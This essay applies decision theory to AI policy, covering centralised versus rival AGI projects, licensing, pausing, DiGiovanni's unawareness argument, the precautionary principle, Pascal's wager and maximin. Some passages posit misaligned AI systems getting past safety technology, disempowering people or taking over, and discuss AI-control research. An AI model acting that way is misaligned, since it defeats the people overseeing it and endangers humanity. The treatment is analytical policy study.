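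Actual proposals differ along these lines. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will probably pose extreme risks unless people develop it cautiously. It recommends that a central project find out early how hard alignment is, so that the project can halt if it is not on track. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought suggests that people work on improving either arrangement instead of trying to bring about a single project.

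The conflict also arises in technical work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misaligned AI and people who misuse AI both threaten catastrophe, and that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Making AI do what its users want also helps users who want to do harm, so people could regret it if misuse turns out to be the greater danger.

### Four ways to survive

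In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI for thousands of years. They find four main "survival stories", each with different recommendations.

| Story | Why humanity survives | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
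| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy us | Fund alignment research and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Build tools for detection and work hard to prevent accidents |

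The clearest conflict is over whether to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time. Preventing an accident can therefore increase the danger later, and people who expect a ban to save us should look for ways to make accidents lead to one. They may also prefer letting companies release systems and holding them liable for any harm to requiring licenses, because licensing would prevent more of the accidents that build support for a ban. People who rely on oversight would want to prevent those accidents.

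Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. A given accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and preventing it avoids real harm. The conflict is also smaller than their example suggests, because near accidents, they say, could also be used to argue for a ban. In 2030, people could save the city and still use what nearly happened to campaign for one.

The four stories also show that people can agree on the size of the risk without agreeing on what to do. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their imagined forecasters gives technical plateau a 10% chance of success, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. She puts the chance of destruction at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A second forecaster who swapped her figures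 for cultural plateau and alignment would get the same total, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. But she thinks there is a 36% chance that alignment will save us and an 18% chance that a ban (cultural plateau) will, while his figures are 9% and 45%, so they have good reason to support different measures.

Even these figures do not settle which measure is best, because that also depends on how much each measure would change the chances, as Cappelen and colleagues recognise. A ban may be the most likely way to survive even if one more campaigner can do little to bring it about. The stories also cannot serve directly as the columns of a decision table, because the columns must be independent of the action, and whether humanity bans the research depends partly on who campaigns for a ban. The columns would have to describe background facts instead, such as how hard alignment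 is or whether governments would respond to a disaster with a ban.

### Defending a compromise

A supporter of licensing can reply that a measure can be right without being best in any state. In the miners puzzle, for example, blocking neither shaft is right even though it is not the best action wherever the miners are. This is a good reply, but a supporter who makes it gives up the either-way argument, because whether such a hedge is right depends on how large the gains and losses are.

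Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Gibbard's observation that ranking the outcomes from best to worst does not settle what someone ought to do. They describe a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road. Almost certainly no car is coming, and if none is, it would be best to speed through. She should slow down anyway, because she might cause a crash. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead, she might as well keep going, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes.

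The choice about AI developers depends in the same way on how good or bad the outcomes would be. Suppose the wrong arrangement would cause only a disappointing decade, worth 2, instead of a catastrophe, worth −100.

| | Careless developers are the danger | One developer's seizure of power is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One central project | 10 | 2 |
| Many rival developers | 2 | 10 |
| A few licensed developers | 4 | 4 |

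The ranking within each column has not changed, and licensing is still second best in both. But at even odds the central project and the rival developers are now worth 6 each, which makes licensing the worst choice, and it is not the best at any other odds. A compromise can be best in a symmetrical table like this only if it gains more over the wrong measure than it loses to the right one. Licensing gains 104 and loses 6 in the original table, but here it gains 2 and loses 6.

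The odds also matter, though a rough estimate may be enough. With the original values, licensing is best if the chance that carelessness is the danger is between about 5.5% and 94.5%. A legislator who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 90% can therefore vote for the same bill, but one who puts it at 98% should prefer the central project.

The better licensing works, the wider this range is. Its value of 4 corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of about 5.5% in either column. If inspectors missed more and the chance rose to 20%, licensing would be worth −12 and would be best only if each danger had at least a 20% chance of being the real one. At 50%, licensing would be no better than tossing a coin between the other two measures.

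## Possibilities missing from the table

The range of odds at which licensing is best was calculated on the assumption that carelessness and a seizure of power are the only two dangers. The first premise of an either-way argument is a similar assumption, that the listed states are all the relevant ones. The conclusion can depend heavily on this assumption, as it does in a calculation by a supporter of the PauseAI movement, which campaigns for a halt to building more powerful AI. The calculation compares building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100, and counts a future in which AI never surpasses people as zero.

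| | Build by 2034 | Wait until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | $10<sup>26</sup> | $10<sup>26</sup> − $10<sup>24</sup> |
| Value if it goes badly | −$10<sup>18</sup> | −$10<sup>18</sup> |
| Expected value | about $5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about $7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The $10<sup>24</sup> is an allowance for the people who would die or suffer during the extra 66 years. It is only 1% of the value of success, so waiting is better if it raises the chance of success from 50% to anything above 50.5%. If the delay reduced that value by 10%, a rise to 56% would be enough. The author invites readers to try their own numbers and thinks that no reasonable ones would reverse the result. The author asks them to make the chance of success in 2100 at least 20 percentage points higher than the one they assign to 2034, so waiting comes out better whatever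 figure they start from.

One reader objected that the calculation ignores the possibility that civilisation might collapse for good without advanced AI, which would also destroy the value of the future. The author replied that people could adjust the numbers for this, but doubted that it would matter. However, the recipe doesn't account for such a collapse, since it only ever raises the chance of success for those who wait.

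The table below adds the missing state. A success in 2034 is worth 100. The first three columns restate the original calculation, with chances of 50%, 20% and 30%. The last column is the missing state, in which some other disaster will end civilisation before 2100 unless a superintelligence prevents it. Building one by 2034 is worth 50 in that state because it has a 50% chance of success.

| | Goes well even in 2034 | Goes well only after the wait | Goes badly either way | Another disaster before 2100 |
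|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build by 2034 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait until 2100 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

If the last column has a chance of *x* and the others shrink in proportion, building is worth 50 and waiting is worth 69.3 × (1 − *x*). Building early is then better if *x* is above about 28%, or roughly 0.5% a year. That is five times the yearly risk in Binder's illustration, so the author may be right that waiting is still better. But if waiting raised the chance of success only to 55%, a disaster risk of about 8% would be enough to make building early better, and changing the values in the first three columns could not have shown this.

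Other omissions matter less or favour waiting. The same reader doubted that a future run by misaligned AI would be worthless, but building early would be the better choice only if that future were worth over 95% as much as a success. The author notes that the case for waiting is stronger if AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale.

### Columns that are too broad

If "safe as built" means "not dangerous as built", the two columns of the company's table cover every possibility. But the "safe" column then includes both worlds with a careful rival and worlds with a careless one, where a pause may backfire. A single number for the pause in that column averages over both, so it depends on how likely the careless rival is. The pause is dominant without relying on probabilities only if it is at least as good as not pausing in every world the column includes.

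Adding a column for "everything else" doesn't solve the problem of missing possibilities, because someone still has to fill in its cells. They can't say that pausing is at least as good in that column without knowing something about possibilities they haven't thought of.

### Better at every reasonable probability

The PauseAI calculation uses probabilities, so it is not strictly an either-way argument. Its author makes the weaker claim that the same action is better on every *reasonable* estimate. People who say that a measure is right "whatever the outcome" may be making only this weaker claim.

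In the running example, if delay causes a loss, pausing gains 55*p* − 2 relative to deploying, where *p* is the probability of danger. If every reasonable estimate of *p* lies between 5% and 20%, the gain is between 0.75 and 9, so pausing is better on all of them. If reasonable estimates run from 1% to 20%, the gain is between −1.45 and 9, so neither option is better on all of them. Pausing is worse if the systems are safe, so dominance fails, but the weaker claim can still justify a pause when the estimates fall in the first range. Its defender has to give a reason for excluding estimates below about 3.6%, where deploying is better.

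Some theorists use a range like this to describe one person's beliefs. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, imagine an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B, whose movements nobody understands well. Standard Bayesians use one precise probability to model how strongly someone should believe that it will land on a side marked A. Others think that the person's evidence doesn't support any particular number, and use a *set* of probabilities instead.

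With a set of probabilities, one has to compare the options at each probability. If *p* is between 5% and 20%, deploying is worth between −12 and 4.5, and pausing between −3 and 5.25. Pausing is the better option despite the overlap between these ranges, because both options have their low values at the same *p*, and pausing is worth more at every *p* from 5% to 20%.

Two options aren't equally good just because neither is better across the whole range. Suppose the range is 1% to 20% and someone offers the company a bonus worth 0.5 for pausing. If the options had been equally good, the bonus would make pausing better. But with the bonus, the gain from pausing runs from −0.95 to 9.5, so the company still can't rank the options, just as an extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the album and the ring.

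### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

If enough possibilities are missing, the reasonable range may be too wide to settle anything. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this is true for *impartial altruists*, people who want to do good for everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. He uses *unawareness* to mean that some possible futures have not occurred to us at all and that we can describe the others only in broad terms.

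1. List the hypotheses about the future that come to mind, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", and add a catch-all for every world they do not cover.
2. Divide each hypothesis into more specific versions. A misaligned superintelligence might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1% of it to people.
3. Give each version a value, and use a set of probability distributions for how likely the versions are. One distribution might give the paperclips 80% and the other version 20%, while another does the reverse.
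4. Calculate the expected value of a strategy under every distribution. The results together are its *unawareness-inclusive expected value*.
5. Count one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

If the paperclips are worth 0 and the future with a share for people is worth 10, the expected value in step 4 is 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second. DiGiovanni thinks it would be arbitrary to pick a number between them. He calls two strategies incomparable when neither has the higher expected value under every distribution and they aren't exactly equal.

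He gives two reasons why this will happen to impartial altruists all the time. First, the possibilities we know about may be a biased sample. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of AI systems and then learns that her campaign might help misaligned systems take over, by winning them sympathy. She now has some reason to expect other unwelcome surprises, but no way to tell how many or how serious. People who like to act may also think more readily of reasons for acting. Second, finer categories do not help enough. Each new feature multiplies the number of categories, and even the smallest ones people can manage contain both very good and very bad futures.

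His main example is research on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four kinds, estimates how the research changes the chance of each, and gives each a value. In one pair of estimates, he changes only the value of a future under well-meaning humans.

| Kind of future | Change in its chance | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
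|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems disempower people and settle space | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Well-meaning humans settle space | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

He admits that he made the numbers up, because he is arguing that nobody has reason to settle on narrower ranges. Still, the second estimate makes a future under well-meaning humans worse than one in which AI systems have taken over, and many readers will exclude it for that reason. In another pair of his estimates, the human future is better. The net effect in that pair changes from +0.0005 to −0.0045 because the research makes a takeover half a percentage point more likely instead of half a percentage point less likely, perhaps by making AI companies complacent. Excluding that pair would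 require evidence about how the companies will behave.

He also applies the argument to an AI pause. In his example, someone has thought hard about whether campaigning for a pause would lower the risk of extinction or backfire, and she finds neither case clearly stronger, but not exactly equal either. She gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter calling for a pause, and the number later reaches 40,000. If she had thought the two effects equally likely, the new signatures should lead her to favour campaigning. He thinks that in her actual position they should not, because a little extra evidence doesn't help someone who has no idea which effect is more likely. If she puts the chance that campaigning helps anywhere between 30% and 70%, and the signatures raise both figures by a percentage point, the range still includes 50%.

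*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument with three premises. The first is that to justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that action the higher expected value. The second is that we have no grounds to expect this if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. The third is that our understanding is that coarse for any two actions. Together, the premises imply that concern for the impartial good gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

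On this view, inaction is no better than the alternatives, and people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. DiGiovanni also accepts that people can compare options well enough when they pursue local goals, so a legislator who wants to protect her constituents for the next twenty years may be able to rank a pause against a release. But anyone who defends a pause by appealing to trillions of future people, as in the PauseAI calculation, relies on the kind of comparison that DiGiovanni rejects.

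### Acting on a best guess

Many critics reply that a best guess is good enough. They point out that unawareness affects everybody. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't list every way it might kill her, but she eats it anyway. Skilled forecasters also predict wars and elections better than chance without a complete list of what could happen. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so people can have good reasons for a belief without being able to state them.

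DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. People understand sandwiches and have a long record of eating them safely, whereas nobody has a record of improving the whole future. People who have tried to improve it have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. He says a comparison becomes unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that the line between justified and unjustified comparisons is unclear. A forecaster's probability of a war next year also depends on choices she could have made differently, yet it is often useful.

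Another reply is that if we have no idea whether unknown effects favour pausing or deploying, we should treat them as cancelling out and decide based on what we do know. DiGiovanni responds that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from believing that its average is exactly zero. He adds that when we discover one new possibility, we should revise our view of those still undiscovered, so that they no longer cancel out.

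Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill deny that the reasonable range is so wide. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable probability function puts the benefit of reducing AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives a different account of how new arguments reverse conclusions. He says that he often already had all the relevant facts but had not yet worked out what they implied together.

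### What the rule can still decide

*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports on a competition that drew 76 essays about DiGiovanni's argument, with DiGiovanni as one of three judges. Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that even someone who accepts sets of probabilities can rank some actions if random choices are allowed. In the choice between one central AI project and many rival developers, suppose a third option, licensing a few companies, is worth −50 whichever danger is real. If the probability that carelessness is the danger could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, licensing can't be ranked against either of the other two. But tossing a coin to choose between the central project and rival developers is worth −45 whatever the probability, so it is better than licensing.

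More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action is not best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other actions is better under every one. People can then reject that action without choosing a distribution as their best guess. Jesse Clifton, another judge, liked the argument but was not persuaded to give much weight to the actions it doesn't rule out. Such an action may be best under one distribution and terrible under the rest. He also wondered whether anyone could tell in practice which actions the argument rules out.

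Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that under DiGiovanni's rule a single distribution that gives a different result can abruptly change the verdict. In the running example, if the lowest reasonable probability of danger is 4% and the highest is 20%, the rule favours the pause. If the lowest is 3%, it favours neither option. Vinding prefers a graded score and suggests dividing the distance between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The pause would score about 0.35 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so a small change in the evidence changes the score only slightly. Clifton doubts that people know the boundaries of their ranges well enough to calculate a score, and a lower bound of 4% is hardly easier to defend than a best guess of 4%.

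A pseudonymous essay on *bracketing*, which shared second prize, proposes asking whether an action is better or worse for each affected person, and setting aside everyone for whom we can't tell. If we couldn't tell whether a policy was better or worse for any future person, we could then judge it by its effects on people alive today. But DiGiovanni fears that bracketing will seldom settle anything, since most actions seem good for some distant people and bad for others.

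### Agents that learn by acting

A computer can partly test whether imprecise beliefs make people worse at deciding. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote *The Learning Trap* (2026), which reports three simple models. A software engineer chose this line of criticism, reproduced the results and submitted the essay to the competition.

In the first model, agents choose 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful, and each attempt gives imperfect information about the project's value. The averages below come from 300 runs.

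| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Starts from one set of odds and updates it | 661 |
| Free-picking | Starts from many sets of odds and picks at random among options that nothing clearly beats | 670 |
| Cautious | Starts from the same sets of odds and acts only if even its lowest estimate is above 0 | 0 |

The cautious agent never acted in any run. Its estimates were too wide to justify acting, and they stayed wide because it never acted. The free-picking agent started with the same beliefs, but it learned enough from its random choices to cut its acceptable options from eleven to one. The harm therefore came entirely from treating the safe option as the default, not from imprecision.

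The second model supports DiGiovanni. In each of 200,000 trials, an agent chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never found out the result. Acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar area that yields 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p* the new area yields 2 per step; otherwise the agent loses 50 once and returns to the familiar area. If the agent has *T* steps, exploring is better when *p* is above 51/(*T* + 51), which is 34% for 100 steps and 9% for 500. An agent that knows only that *p* is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, and it doesn't need a best guess of *p* to decide.

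DiGiovanni gave three answers in the comments on *The Learning Trap*. First, he had never recommended inaction as a default. Second, in the model one visit reveals everything that matters, whereas real exploration may reveal some considerations but miss others that would reverse the conclusion. Third, nobody knows how many steps remain. In the essay's example, exploring is better across the whole range of *p* only if the agent has more than 289 steps. If it might have 100 or 500, the two policies are incomparable again.

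The model also allows the agent to retreat after a bad experience. If the unfamiliar area could destroy the agent, exploring would be worth 2*Tp* and staying *T*, so exploring would be better only if *p* were above 50%, however long the horizon. Someone who fears that the first superintelligence might kill everyone therefore can't use the model to argue for building it and learning from the result.

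### Comparing the worst cases

*From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026) proposes replacing DiGiovanni's rule with maximin, which breaks some of the ties that his rule leaves. Under maximin, a patient should take a medicine if the worst result of taking it is a longer stay in hospital and the worst result of refusing it is death.

His rule requires an option to have a higher expected value under every probability distribution. The essay makes the rule sound much stricter by describing it as requiring the option to come out ahead in every scenario. When the chance of danger is between 5% and 20%, the company's pause meets his rule even though it loses 2 if the systems are safe.

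Maximin doesn't settle whether to pause AI development either. Without a pause, companies might release a misaligned system before anyone notices the fault. During a pause, reckless developers might do the same, and careful companies might then release all their held-back work at once when it ends. The essay treats these worst cases as equally severe. It suggests looking next at how much people could improve each one, through testing and staged release if development continues, or through agreements and safety rules if it stops. It also acknowledges that the worst case in any such comparison is only the worst anyone has imagined.

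## Arguments from the worst case

A pause that delays the benefits of safe systems does not dominate, so its defenders often point to the worst case instead. They grant that a pause might prove unnecessary, but they think releasing a dangerous system would be so much worse that nobody needs to know the odds. Craven's grid was an argument of this kind. Philosophers and lawyers have developed more careful ones, some meant to work at any probability and others only once a danger is plausible enough.

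### The precautionary principle

In law and politics, this reasoning is usually called the precautionary principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version of the principle. The *damage condition* is how bad the feared effect has to be. The *knowledge condition* is how much people have to know about whether an activity would cause that effect. If both conditions are met, people should apply the *remedy*, which may be anything from more research to a ban.

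| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Harm to human health or the environment | There is a threat, even if science has not fully established causes and effects | Take precautionary measures |
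| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | The activity could possibly cause it | Apply the proposed remedy |

The first version comes from a United Nations conference. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the second, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Manson formulated the third to criticise it.

The Rio version is very weak. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions comply with it as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. The Wingspread version is stronger, but how strong depends on what counts as a threat. If the slightest hint of harm is enough, every risky activity calls for precautions. If a threat counts only when there is good evidence for it, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. Turner and Hartzell call this the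 *threshold problem*, and they doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible.

They find the remedy just as unclear. People can give up an activity, make an accident less likely, limit the damage, or arrange in advance to repair it. For AI, these might mean halting training, testing models before release, restricting what a model can access, and making companies insure against the harm they cause. Two legislators who accept the principle could vote for different measures. Choosing the most effective one also takes some understanding of how the harm would happen, which people may lack.

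### Pascal's wager

The catastrophe principle requires only a possibility of disaster, however improbable. In this respect it resembles Pascal's wager, the mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument in his *Pensées* (1670) for betting on God by living a religious life.

The philosopher Ian Hacking separated several arguments in Pascal's text in 1972, and Alan Hájek largely follows his division in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. In the first argument, someone who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not. Hájek calls this *superdominance*, because the worst result of betting is at least as good as the best result of not betting. Ordinary dominance requires less. When delay was free in the running example, pausing dominated deploying but did not superdominate it, because pausing with dangerous systems was worth −45, less than the 10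 from deploying safe ones.

One action superdominates another when its worst result is at least as good as the other's best. Its expected value is then at least as high even if choosing it changes the odds, so the argument for it doesn't need to assume independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek later argued that superdominance still doesn't make betting on God rationally required.

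The idea is much older than Pascal. Around the year 300, the Christian writer Arnobius argued that believing does no harm if God's promises prove empty, while not believing means the greatest loss if they prove true. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin compares Arnobius's argument with the precautionary principle and rewrites it as an argument for cutting carbon emissions. In his version, the cuts bring no danger but may bring "some inconvenience". Inconvenience is a loss, so this is no longer a dominance argument.

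Pascal faced the same difficulty, since a religious life takes time and means giving up some pleasures. His best-known argument allows for this loss by using expected value. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, count his other three arguments as dominance arguments and set out this one roughly as follows.

| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
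| Bet on God | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| Do not bet | Finite | Finite | Finite |

Someone who bets on God may now be worse off if God does not exist. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so betting has the higher expected value for anyone who gives God's existence any chance. The argument uses a probability, but it only requires that probability to be above zero.

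However, if a reward is infinite, even a tiny chance of it has infinite expected value. Suppose someone buys a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and decides to bet on God only if hers wins. On this reasoning, her plan is as good as betting on God outright. The same problem would ruin the case for a pause, which halves the chance of a catastrophe in the running example. If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, half the chance would be exactly as bad as the whole chance, so the company would have no reason to pause.

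Hájek and Jackson discuss using a very large finite value instead. Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. The reward only has to be large enough to persuade that person. One can do the same for the pause. If the least worried legislator puts the danger at one in a million, pausing has the higher expected value for her if a catastrophe is worth less than about −4 million, on a scale where releasing safe systems is worth 10. For a legislator who puts it at one in a billion, the figure is about −4 billion. With finite values there is always a break-even probability, though it may be lower than anyone's estimate.

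### When the remedy may be the catastrophe

Pascal's critics object that there are many possible gods, one of whom might reward people who follow the evidence and punish anyone who believes in order to collect a prize. Manson raises a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, that the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts in carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power and a nuclear war follows. This is unlikely, but the principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible, so it would forbid both making the cuts and not making them.

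The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly to a strong precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at great expense. He argues that regulation creates such risks too, so the principle rules out every option and leaves governments paralysed. Alan Randall replies that most versions of the principle cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair defence of those versions, but it means that someone has to compare the two risks.

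Franklin thinks the many-gods objection is frivolous. Risk managers at a nuclear power plant don't abandon precautions just because someone can imagine one backfiring. They deal with the dangers they have evidence for and assign the rest a probability of zero. Franklin would include a hypothesis in the decision table only if there is some reasonable ground for believing it. This keeps fanciful catastrophes from undermining the argument, but it also limits the argument to catastrophes that are plausible enough to include.

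For AI, the remedy's catastrophe isn't so easy to dismiss. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, begins with this argument against building AI with general intelligence:

1. If an event has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, its risk outweighs any finite benefits.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

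The argument concludes that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Leben requires a plausible chance of catastrophe in order to exclude cases like the 2008 lawsuit claiming that a new particle accelerator might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. He finds all three premises credible, but adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built the superintelligence that could have saved it. He considers this plausible too, and says that the two infinite losses cancel out. Only the finite benefits remain, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that building AI is always the better choice.

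Infinite losses do not cancel, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If both options have an expected value of minus infinity, adding a finite benefit to one leaves it at minus infinity, and the two options come out equal. Suppose instead that the loss of humanity is worth −1,000,000 and the benefits of AI are worth 100. Building AI is then worse if it raises the chance of extinction by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point, and better if it lowers that chance. So the choice depends almost entirely on whether extinction is more likely with AI or without it. Rendall makes a similar point about the climate, where he thinks the answer is clear because high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to bring lasting ruin. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about which option is more likely to end in catastrophe.

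### Maximin and minimax regret

Two rules of decision theory can be used to choose an action without any probabilities. Maximin favours the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* favours the action whose largest *regret* is smallest, where the regret of an outcome is how far it falls short of the best available result in the same state. In the running example with a loss from delay, both rules favour the same action.

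| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 | −100 | 53 |
| Pause for a year | −47 | 8 | −47 | 2 |

Pausing comes out 53 better than deploying if the systems are dangerous and 2 worse if they are safe. Both rules therefore favour the pause, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, far below the break-even probability of 3.6%.

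Ignoring the odds can lead to strange choices. Suppose one action yields 7 in one state of the world and 6 in another, while a second action yields 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first action because its worst result is 6 rather than 5, even if the chance of getting 15 from the second is 99%. Minimax regret does better here. It favours the second action, which can fall short of the alternative by at most 1, whereas the first can fall short by 8. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule partly because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

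The agreement between the rules also depends on the −47. That figure averages over finding the fault in time and missing it, so it already relies on a probability. The next table separates the two cases.

| | Dangerous, repairable within a year | Dangerous, not repairable within a year | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | 8 | −102 | 8 |

Maximin now favours deploying, since −100 is less bad than −102. Minimax regret still favours pausing, by 2 to 108.

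Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that presents the same choice. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake is worth −12, and the harm the iron does to animals that drink the water is worth −5. The worst outcome is −17 with the iron and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours adding the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson sides with maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. If he is right, taking a precaution that might fail can be less cautious than doing nothing.

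The result changes again if we add a possible state in which the company's systems are safe, but some other disaster strikes during the year and releasing them would have averted it.

| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built | Safe, and needed to avert a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −47 | 8 | −100 |

The worst value is now −100 for both actions, so maximin ranks them equally. The largest regret is 53 for deploying and 110 for pausing, so minimax regret favours deploying. If one also separates repairable systems from the others, the figures are 108 and 110, almost a tie. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a disaster that nobody seriously expects changes the result as much as a likely one. People who use these rules therefore need a way to decide which states are realistic enough to include.

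Oddly, minimax regret also allows an option nobody should take to change the ranking of the others. Suppose the company in the first table could also release its systems everywhere at once without safeguards, which would be worth −120 if they were dangerous and 70 if they were safe. The largest regret for this option would be 73, so the company would reject it under this rule. But the possible 70 raises the regret in the right column to 60 for deploying and 62 for pausing. The company should now deploy, although it would have paused without the third option.

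### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, thinks it reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
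4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. Gardiner thinks this version fits familiar cases such as buying insurance. He also thinks it explains the dispute about climate policy, because people who accept the principle can still disagree about whether its conditions hold.

His conditions come close to restoring dominance. Suppose the company could be sure of repairing its systems during the pause, so that pausing was worth 8 in either state, and nobody cared about the difference between 8 and 10. Pausing would then be as good as deploying if the systems were safe and far better if they were dangerous, so the company could decide to pause without estimating the chance of danger. If people did care about the difference, pausing would have the higher expected value only when that chance was above 2/110, or about 1.8%.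 The fourth condition excludes dangers too unlikely to justify even a small loss.

The actual dispute over AI doesn't clearly meet the conditions. Many people would accept that it meets the first, because estimates of the risk vary widely, and the third, because deploying could cause extinction. But Bostrom's patient cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, because they include a cure for his disease. And the company's pause doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because it fails to find the fault half the time.

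Catriona McKinnon gives a moral reason for applying maximin to climate change. She compares a world that has spent money on unnecessary precautions with one in which runaway warming makes survival very difficult. She thinks justice requires making the worst-off people in every generation as well off as possible, and people in the second world would be much worse off. A supporter of a pause in AI development could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe. But Bostrom also appeals to the worst off, meaning people who are already dying.

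Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. If nobody knows the odds, he suggests treating all the states as equally likely and choosing the option with the highest expected value. He says this gives the same answers as Gardiner's principle wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. In the original two-state table, this method favors pausing, at −19.5 against −45 for deploying. When the table also includes the disaster that the systems would have averted, it favors deploying, at about −27 against −46 for pausing. The answer therefore depends on how many states someone lists. Hansson calls it a fallacy to treat real uncertainty as if it were a casino game with known odds.

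Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent. In his formal version, people should prefer whichever option is less likely to have a fatal outcome. He also assumes, roughly, that a good enough chance of a better result can outweigh some small increase in the risk of a fatal one. These two claims are inconsistent when combined with his other conditions on rational choice.

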